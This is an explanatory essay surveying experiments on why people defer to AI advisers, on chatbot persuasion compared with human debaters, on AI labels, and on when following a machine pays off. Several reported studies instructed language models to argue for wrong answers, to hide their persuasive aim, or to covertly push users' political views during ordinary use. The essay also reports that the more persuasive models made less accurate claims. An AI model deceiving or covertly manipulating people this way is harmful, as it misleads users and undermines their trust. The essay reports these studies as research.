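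The results with automatic answers show that people can be influenced by an AI's answer without seeking it out. But none of the experiments gave people the same wrong answers from a human or a reference book, so any ready-made answer might have had a similar effect. Marcoccia and colleagues mention three possible mechanisms, which their experiments do not separate: people may trust the AI, having an answer available may make committing to one feel less risky, or fluent text may suppress the doubt that would normally make people stop.

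### Five conversations with the same adviser

Shaw and Nave's feedback experiment suggested that people can learn to be more selective. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied this learning in more detail in the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered thirty questions, each with two options, and rated how sure they were. Most questions were about physics, probability or logic. One was whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth of the same size. Participants then discussed five of their answers with an adviser in conversations of up to five minutes, and could change each answer afterwards.

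The adviser was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular option and allowed to say false things. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant's own answer in two of these and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether participants adopted its answer. They had warned participants that the adviser might be wrong.

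The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second were not given it. In both experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the student had been very unsure about. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the researchers assigned feedback at random and made the fifth conversation harder for the adviser, which had to argue for a wrong answer when students were, on average, 95% sure of the correct one.

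| Fifth question | Feedback | Persuaded by adviser that had always been right | Persuaded by adviser that had never been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students learned to rely less on the bad adviser only when they got feedback. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that being wrong made the adviser more persuasive.

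The 67% in the third row is the share of students who gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of because an adviser with a perfect record gave them a wrong one. Only 38% did so when they had no feedback and therefore could not know the adviser's record. Feedback protected students from a consistently bad adviser by showing them how accurate it had been, but they could not use it to tell when a good adviser was making its first mistake.

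With only two options per question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can choose the other answer. Students who had fully worked this out would never have followed the adviser. Four wrong answers may be too few to show that an adviser is always wrong, but 61% of the unsure students still followed one they knew had been wrong all four times. In a survey after the last conversation, they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, which suggests that many relied on an adviser they did not trust.

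Students without feedback had some ability to detect bad advice. In the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, it persuaded them 88% of the time if it was right and 54% if it was wrong. But resisting a false claim did not make them more doubtful about what the adviser told them next. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. They also found that students relied heavily on the adviser from the start, and describe trust as something people lose after seeing errors rather than build up through good experiences.

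Even students who knew that the adviser was often wrong could not tell why. The adviser that was never right had been instructed to mislead students, but those who used it and got feedback thought it about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes.

People may also respond too little to errors they do see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. The participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. If the tool kept failing at the same rate, using it was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents on average, but people bid 27, 24 and 21 cents. As errors increased, the value fell by 20 cents and the bids by only 6. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write the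 tool's instructions and may have doubted their ability to do so. All three bids were below the tool's value, which suggests caution about the better tool as well as a weak response to errors.

### Human advisers, bare hints and flattery

Some of the students in Jones and colleagues' third experiment had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming the answer said to be correct, with no reasons. In the fifth round, 17% of them gave up their correct answer after seeing the hint, compared with 42% of the students who had a conversation. With feedback, students learned to discount bad hints too. 25% were persuaded when the hints came from a source that had always been right, and 6% when the source had never been right. Conversation made the advice more persuasive overall, but there was no robust evidence that a good record mattered more in conversation than with hints.

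The fourth experiment compared the language model with human advisers, who were other participants. Both were told to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with a human 65% of the time. In the fifth round, the model persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that may be due to chance.

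This result may have more to do with the quality of the arguments than with people trusting machines over other people. The human advisers wrote messages about a quarter as long as the model's, and some supported true answers with invented facts, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. None of the advisers had special knowledge, so a physics teacher might have done much better.

There is also some evidence that the participants were not deferring to the label "AI". The researchers called every adviser "an advisor". Nearly everyone who talked to the model realised it was an AI, but people who talked to a human could only guess, and about half of them thought they were talking to an AI. Those who thought so were about as likely to be persuaded as those who correctly thought they were talking to a person. One group's rate was 51% and the other's was 47%, a gap too small to mean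 much.

The odds that the model would persuade a participant were about 2.5 times as high if its opening message flattered them, even after adjusting for how the participant had begun the conversation. Flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference. It was also not necessary for persuasion, because the newer model in the fourth experiment was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, down from 40% for the older model in the first three.

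As in Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who enjoyed hard thinking were harder to persuade. Participants who said they knew a lot about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others, although they had initially answered more of the questions on those subjects correctly.

### What conversation adds to older automation

Skitka's cockpit aid announced only a few kinds of event, whereas a chatbot will answer almost any question. Shaw compares chatbots with human experts in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026). A doctor or a lawyer has expertise in one field and takes some effort to consult, but anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot about any field at any time. He worries that people who find a chatbot excellent at writing code will also rely on it for mental health advice, without realising that its accuracy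 there may be very different. None of these experiments tested whether people carry trust from one subject to another.

When a user hesitates, a chatbot can also give reasons, such as a calculation, an analogy or a scientific principle, while a fire warning only repeats itself. This probably explains much of the difference between conversations and bare hints. But reasons do not always matter. In the film experiments, short recorded answers were enough to make "I don't know" almost disappear, and an explanation made no detectable difference to the Korean pension savers. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT gave more facts than the human advisers and justified its recommendations more often, yet people donated about the same amount. Reasons may matter most when someone already has an answer. Few people have a firm belief about Monica's car, so the AI had little need to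 change their minds.

The third difference is that a chatbot's errors look like its correct answers. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments had no gauge to check the adviser against, so they had to find the error in the argument itself, and only those who were already fairly sure of the truth could. People mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, and the researchers estimated that when participants were 50% confident, the model was about as persuasive with false answers as with true ones. When participants were 90% confident, they estimated that true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points.

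Human advisers were worse than the model at defending falsehoods. In the fifth round, they persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing against it, while the model persuaded 78% and 63%. The gap was 32 points for humans and 15 for the model, but the difference between these gaps was not statistically significant, so it is only suggestive. A web search can reveal an error by turning up sources that disagree. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that a chatbot typically gives a single answer, which removes that reason to doubt it.

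### Were people wrong to defer?

The researchers decided how often these chatbots would be wrong, so the results do not show how often people go wrong with real ones. Shaw and Nave had to instruct ChatGPT to give wrong answers. Even so, people in their first experiment did better on average with the chatbot than without it. Based on the accuracy figures, access to it would raise the average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time and people kept behaving the same way. People in the third experiment who received payment and feedback were better at solving the problems alone, and for them the threshold was about 53%. A chatbot that people use every day for such problems would have to be very poor to fall below either threshold.

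Nave accepts much of this. He told The Capitol Forum that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it", and the original paper also says that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational. He worries that people with a faulty chatbot end up less accurate and more confident than they would have been alone. In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), he argues that a good AI system should help people when it is right without harming them when it is wrong. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw singles out education and health care as fields where people should keep thinking for themselves.

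Marcoccia and colleagues reply differently, arguing that because their AI was almost always wrong, the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This shows that deferring worked out badly, but not that it was unreasonable, because the participants did not know that the AI was unreliable and may well have been used to better ones. When the researchers tried the six questions on three leading chatbots, all three failed on Monica's car but were frequently right on the other questions, so someone who had used such systems had reason to expect a correct answer about a film. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the AI is usually right.

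A similar objection applies to the students who gave up correct answers they were sure of. Jones and colleagues chose questions that mislead people, and 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A student who changed her mind after a good argument from an adviser with a perfect record was not obviously foolish.

The stakes were also low. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, and the other two teams paid 10 or 20 cents. People were more careful when they had money to gain or lose, so they might be more careful still about a medical decision. However, unlike participants in the feedback experiments, a patient would seldom find out within seconds whether the chatbot had been right. Jones and colleagues think such prompt, clear feedback is rare in real life, where results may arrive late, have several possible causes or never arrive.

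Past experience with accurate chatbots can explain why people trusted a new one at first, but it does not explain well why students who had seen a chatbot fail four times in a row accepted its answer to the fifth question. Those students were unsure of their own answers, and the chatbot still gave an argument for its answer.

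## Whether chatbots persuade because people think them smart

A good argument can persuade people who think little of whoever makes it. Many of the students who followed a chatbot after it had been wrong four times in a row also rated it unreliable, so the reasons it gave may have persuaded them more than its reputation did.

Chatbots might persuade people because they seem expert or impartial. What they say might also persuade people, because it includes more facts than a person would supply or is tailored to the listener. Suppose a chatbot convinces a man that his town should allow taller buildings. If the same sentences in an anonymous leaflet would have convinced him just as well, his opinion of the chatbot's intelligence made no difference, and Weizenbaum's "hence perhaps" doesn't describe his case.

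### Two ways of taking in an argument

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s, predicts that a source's standing will most influence people who give the message little thought. "Elaboration" means thinking about a message by checking its reasons, comparing them with what one already knows and looking for objections. People with the motive and ability to do this take the central route, and whether they change their minds depends on the quality of the arguments. People who are tired, distracted or uninterested take the peripheral route and rely on simple cues, such as the speaker's credentials. If a town proposes taller buildings, a resident whose garden they would overshadow will probably read the case for them closely, while someone who lives fifty miles away may only notice that a professor of planning supports them.

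Chatbots can persuade by either route, according to *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026). They can produce reasons and counterarguments for people to weigh, while their fluency and confident tone can act as cues. The number of arguments can also be a cue, because a reader who sees twenty claims may assume the case is strong without weighing any of them.

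### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the study in which an AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers did, also measured changes of opinion. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

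The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research each, and earned more if they persuaded better. Most later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

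| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with an unpolitical chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so a label cannot explain the AI's lead. They also did not ask participants to guess which it was. Many may have recognised the AI, since it answered almost instantly with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

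In one experiment, the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and participants rated it about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned from it.

This suggests that the AI won by supplying more information. But an AI that produces 300 well-organised words in a second may also seem cleverer than one that takes a minute and a half to write 55. The restriction, which reduced the information the AI gave, may therefore also have made it seem less clever, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

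Across the groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and people. But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12 claims per conversation, even though they made only four or five, judging by the increase the study reports.

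Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, so an AI that persuaded mainly through superficial cues should have had a short-lived effect. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Both effects had mostly worn off, but the AI's had not faded faster.

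### More facts, fewer of them true

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, gives better evidence about content because it randomly varied how the AI argued. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from human campaigning, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

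Tailoring arguments to a participant's personal information, such as their age, politics or reasons for their view, added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for either tailored messages or interactive conversations over a single generic message. In the British experiments, however, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model. A conversation lasting several turns has room for more facts than a 200-word text, so this advantage may not come from the back-and-forth itself.

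Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. The researchers also tried a system that generated at least a dozen replies and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and cut their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

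The false claims seem to have been a by-product of this search for facts. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce more facts may run out of accurate ones.

### The same words from a person or a machine

Researchers can test whether a message's supposed author affects its persuasiveness by keeping the words the same and changing who people think wrote them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. Support rose by 9.7 points on average, with no significant differences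 between the groups.

Nearly everyone believed the labels, so disbelief cannot explain the result. Both labels described an expert, and neither made the message significantly more persuasive than no label, which is some evidence against the importance of expertise. However, the experiment could have missed a difference of one or two points, and few people had strong views about the policies.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief they held, and a language model argued against it with facts. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, whichever label people saw, and making the model write more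 like a person made no difference.

In their final comments, 45% of participants in the "expert" group clearly referred to a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Belief fell by about the same amount whether participants thought they had talked to a person or an AI.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected a chatbot to persuade better if people knew it was an AI, because they might find a machine more neutral and be less afraid of losing face in front of it. They found the opposite when they tested this with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a human.

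The supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, none of whom would have special knowledge of viruses. If sources persuaded people by seeming smart, a powerful AI should have done at least as well as a communication student. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the human label's advantage.

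One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human. This may have left a more trusting group among those told they were talking to a human. The excluded participants were similar to the others in age, education and initial belief, but they may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

Earlier labelling experiments also had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a human. In another, people who did not know the source of the legal advice they read were more willing to act on a language model's than on a lawyer's. Few of these results suggest that people are persuaded because they know they are dealing with an AI, and where the label made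 a difference, it usually made the AI less persuasive.

Hiding the machine's identity is hard in a live chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Opinion moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent notice that the content came from an AI. But in every group, 98% to 99% of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Since people recognised the AI even without the label, the study shows that labels have little effect in such chats, but not what would happen if people believed they were talking to a person. The experiments by Boissin's and Ballot's teams are better evidence on that question.

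### Motives matter more than the label

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the AI notice and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. The chatbot had the same instructions in every group, so what people knew about the chatbot halved its effect.

A general warning can have a similar effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models make mistakes, can follow instructions to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in political attitudes by about 48%, but did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

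Suspicion of political bias had a smaller effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources sympathetic to the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28%.

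The elaboration likelihood model suggests that people might use a message about a chatbot as a shortcut, dismissing the chatbot without considering what it says. But the participants who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued more. Information about a source can therefore affect how people examine its arguments, as well as whether they examine them at all.

These experiments mostly changed what people thought about the chatbot's motives, not its competence. Someone who learns that a salesman works on commission does not think him less competent, and may be more careful because he is good at his job. The large effect of disclosing the chatbot's purpose is therefore evidence that how people regard a source matters, but not that its apparent intelligence does.

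Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, think most experiments pay too little attention to how users imagine the chatbot. One user may think it draws on all available knowledge, while another may think it speaks for its owners. Wardle and her co-authors read conversations from an earlier experiment on conspiracy theories and found people who resisted the chatbot because they considered it naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

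An AI label could have an average effect close to zero if it makes some people more receptive and others less so. Gallegos and colleagues looked for such differences and found that older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. They found no such differences by party, education, or experience with AI. They did not ask people how intelligent they thought the AI was, though that would be the most relevant difference.

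Carrillo and colleagues come closer to measuring this. They had 770 Italians talk to a language model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. People who trusted language models more reported larger changes of opinion. So did people who enjoy hard thinking, although such people were harder to persuade in the experiments with wrong answers. Perhaps they resist bad answers but are open to good arguments. Participants reported these changes themselves, and the researchers did not manipulate trust, so the study cannot show that trust caused the persuasion.

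### Eight weeks of passing remarks

In all of these experiments, the researchers arranged the persuasive message or conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They built an assistant with web search and voice features, and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they instructed the assistant to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other users had an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

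The researchers treated one survey question as a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. The eight weeks of covert argument moved this vote by 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 percentage points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert argument had a just detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the conversation's.

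One reason was that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Rarity was only part of the explanation, because even among people who encountered the argument because of the instruction, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of that of the open conversation. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

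The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many covert remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for such a remark in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of actually receiving the argument was about two-fifths as large as that of the open conversation.

This is some evidence that an assistant's standing matters little. Users had come to trust the assistant slightly more during the first month, and few would have thought hard about a passing remark on basic income while asking about something else. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a respected source should have its greatest advantage in this situation, yet the remarks had little effect. People who already trusted the platform seemed to change their views more than those who did not, but the difference could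 be due to chance. The assistant was also deliberately restrained, and a blunt recommendation might have had more effect.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. Voters moved 3.5 points towards the position of a model the researchers had steered, but the same models had no detectable effect in natural conversation. Talking about politics with an impressive machine is apparently not enough to change people's views if the machine doesn't argue for a position.

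### Opinions, intentions and actions

AI's advantage over people is also less general than the contest with the debaters suggests. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI and human communicators were about equally persuasive overall. AI was worse than people at changing what participants intended to do, but did not differ significantly from them in changing attitudes or actual behaviour. Because these results compare AI with people, they do not establish that AI changes attitudes more than it changes intentions. Most of the experiments predate today's chatbots. A newer review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), attributes much of the disagreement between studies to differences in context.

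Changing an opinion and prompting an action may also require different methods. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the second of two experiments, the models raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Combining all the strategies worked best.

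The models changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported a petition, but got signatures mostly from people who already did. A supporter who signs after a chatbot encourages her is acting on a view she already held, so counting her signature as deference would exaggerate how far people defer to AI.

### Taking the facts on trust

Someone who changes her mind because she finds an argument convincing is not simply deferring, since she has judged the argument herself. But she may still defer about the facts. If a chatbot tells her that rents fell by a tenth in a city that allowed taller buildings, she can work out for herself what follows for her own town, but she probably can't check the figure during the conversation, so her conclusion rests on a fact she has taken from the chatbot.

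People seem to readily accept statements they can't easily test, much as they accept wrong answers from a chatbot. In the experiments with the debaters, true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

This kind of deference does not appear to depend on believing that the speaker is an especially clever machine, because people accepted the same material at least as readily when it was attributed to a human. It depends more on people assuming that the speaker is not trying to manipulate them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, the effect was about half as large when people knew that the chatbot was arguing for a fixed position and had been instructed to hide this.

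None of these experiments varied only how intelligent people believed the AI to be while keeping the conversation the same. A reputation for intelligence might make a chatbot more persuasive, particularly on technical subjects, where people who cannot follow the argument have to judge it by its source. But chatbots can change minds without that reputation on political questions and conspiracy theories, the subjects researchers have mostly studied.

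## When following the machine is the better choice

Whether someone deferred too much to a machine depends on what they could have known when they decided, not on how a single answer turned out. A woman who follows a program that is right 99 times in 100 will follow a wrong answer about once in a hundred. Researchers would count that case as over-reliance. But if nothing distinguished the wrong answer from the other 99, she had no reason to reject it, and rejecting more answers would mostly have meant rejecting correct ones.

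Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter standard from research on AI advice, under which people rely on an AI appropriately only if they can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones and act on the difference. Someone who follows every recommendation of a more accurate system may get better results, but Raees and Papangelis regard her as merely complying. The standard is a good goal for designers of such systems, since a user who could spot the errors would do better still. But it is a poor test of whether a particular user has deferred too much, because a user who can't spot the errors may have no better option than to follow the system.

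### How much weight a machine's estimate deserves

Suppose an estate agent and a program both value houses. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero over many houses. The standard deviation of the agent's errors, a measure of their typical size, is h, and the program's is m. The correlation between their errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion.

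The agent sees the program's figure and moves a share w of the way towards it. The variance of her final error (the square of its standard deviation) is then

(1 − w)²h² + w²m² + 2w(1 − w)rhm

and it is smallest when

w = (h² − rhm) / (h² + m² − 2rhm)

This is the ideal value of the weight of advice that researchers measure in experiments.

If h is 20 and m is 10, in thousands of pounds, and the errors are unrelated, then w is 400/500, or 0.8. An agent who values a house at £300,000 when the program's estimate is £330,000 should settle on £324,000. Her typical error falls to about £8,900, below the program's £10,000. Her own errors are twice as large as the program's, but her estimate still improves the result because it goes wrong for different reasons.

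If r is 0.5, then w is 300/300, or 1, and she should adopt the program's figure. The two might make related errors because both rely on the same recent sales nearby. Her estimate then repeats part of the program's error and adds more of her own, so it contributes nothing. In general, w is 1 when r equals m/h. If r is higher than that, the formula puts the best estimate beyond the program's figure, on the far side from hers, though few people would know r well enough to make that adjustment.

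Compromising with the program can be less accurate than copying its estimate. If the agent's errors are unrelated to the program's and she splits the difference, her typical error is about £11,200, which is larger than the program's. To beat the program, she has to move more than 60% of the way to its estimate.

The formula assumes that neither party is biased. If the program's valuations are £15,000 too high on average and nobody corrects for this, the ideal weight in the first example drops from 0.8 to about 0.55. The agent also needs to know h, m and r. A firm that keeps both sets of valuations and the eventual sale prices can estimate all three, but someone who asks a chatbot about one house has to guess.

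### When an answer is worth checking

Often the choice is between accepting an answer and checking it. A check is worth making when

(chance of error) × (chance that the check catches it) × (loss) > cost of the check

where the loss is what an uncaught error would cost.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot when his tax return is due. There is a 3% chance that the answer is wrong, the tax office's website would reveal the error 95% of the time, and filing late costs £100. Checking the website is worth 0.03 × 0.95 × £100, or £2.85, on average. If checking takes two minutes and he values that time at £1, he should check.

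If the chance of error were 0.5%, the check would be worth about 48 pence and he could reasonably skip it. So people who check a machine less often as it improves may be sensible. But if the penalty were £5,000, the check would be worth nearly £24 even at the lower error rate.

It is easy to overlook how likely a check is to catch the error. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure takes almost no effort, but it is almost useless if the chatbot usually repeats its mistake. Checking a second website is also almost useless if its date was copied from the first.

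The rule understates the value of early checks, because the user also learns from each one how reliable the machine is. The rule covers only one person's losses. Deferring can be sound for each person and still harm a group whose members all follow the same machine.

### Losing by relying on oneself

Medical diagnosis offers some of the clearest evidence that people can do worse by preferring their own judgement to a machine's. In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents like a panel of doctors. According to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials.

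박 (2026) reports for a Korean news site, in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, that the 304 cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians without reference materials got 22% right. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes the simulation. A doctor or an AI asks questions and orders tests step by step, and a language model called the Gatekeeper supplies the findings from the patient's case. The doctor or AI therefore has to choose what to find out next and interpret the findings. In that version, coordinating the agents raised the accuracy of ordinary language models by an average of 11 percentage points.

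Suppose a generalist meets a hundred cases as hard as these and performs like the physicians who had reference materials. She would get about 36 right, compared with about 83 if she adopted the system's diagnosis every time. She could do better still by overruling it occasionally, but only in cases where she was more likely to be right than the system was.

Hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or a team, but the study did not compare the system with specialists working together. Its doctors also worked without the system's advice, so the study did not test how well they would use that advice. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

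Specialists have also done worse than a language model on hard cases. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, seven models and 22 gastroenterologists suggested possible diagnoses for 67 difficult cases with digestive symptoms. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covered 76.1% of the diagnoses the researchers counted as instructive, while gastroenterologists who used search engines or other traditional resources covered 45.5%. The study tested how well they suggested diagnoses, which is only part of a specialist's job.

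The gap was smaller in a separate study of emergency patients. An OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, cautioned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time.

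*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (Michigan Public, 2026) explains that the OpenAI model also worked from text alone, whereas doctors have to attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. A doctor who can see the patient has information the model lacks, so her errors should be less closely related to the model's. Under the valuation formula, her opinion may still deserve some weight, even if she is less accurate than the model overall.

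### Why a person and a machine may do no better than the machine

Whether a person and a machine together do better than either one alone depends on how they settle their disagreements. Suppose the machine is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the person on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. In a hundred questions, they will disagree on about 34, with the machine right on about 27 of those and the person on about 7.

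If she always follows the machine, she gets 90 right. If she follows it in a random half of their disagreements, she gets 80. To get more than 90, she has to keep some of the seven answers that only she got right while giving up fewer of the 27 that only the machine got right. Her accuracy alone doesn't show that she can do this.

In Skitka's flight simulator, a student who obeyed the automated aid perfectly and did nothing else would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. Students with the aid averaged 88.7, so their supervision added less than one correct event. They correctly handled about 5.7 of the aid's twelve failures but missed about five events on which it was correct.

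Shaw and Nave's first experiment suggests that people could do much worse than a very accurate adviser by not always following it. If the participants had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would have solved about 69% of the reasoning problems, compared with 95% if they had copied every answer. Much of the gap would come from the nearly half of problems on which they didn't open the chatbot, though they would probably have used it more if they had known how accurate it was.

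When a person and a machine do better together than either could alone, researchers call it "complementary performance". There is little evidence on how experts might achieve it. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Twenty tested novices, and only two tested people with experience of the field or of AI. Novices are the least likely to recognise a machine's mistakes, so experts might contribute more.

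### Why "it is smart" says little about a single answer

All of these calculations depend on the chance that a particular answer is wrong. A machine's general reputation is a poor guide to that chance, because today's models can do advanced mathematics and still miscount the mugs in a photograph.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions that required skills such as counting objects, reading a sign and following an instruction exactly. The questions came in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. In one group, the models had to list the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. The researchers asked each model every question six times.

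The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which requires sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. For the same five models, the average was 86% of the groups.

Part of that drop comes from having sixteen chances to fail instead of one. If every try had an independent 3% chance of failure, a model would succeed on all sixteen only about 61% of the time. The actual success rate was much higher because the failures clustered on particular questions. A user's risk is therefore far above 3% on those questions and below 3% on the rest.

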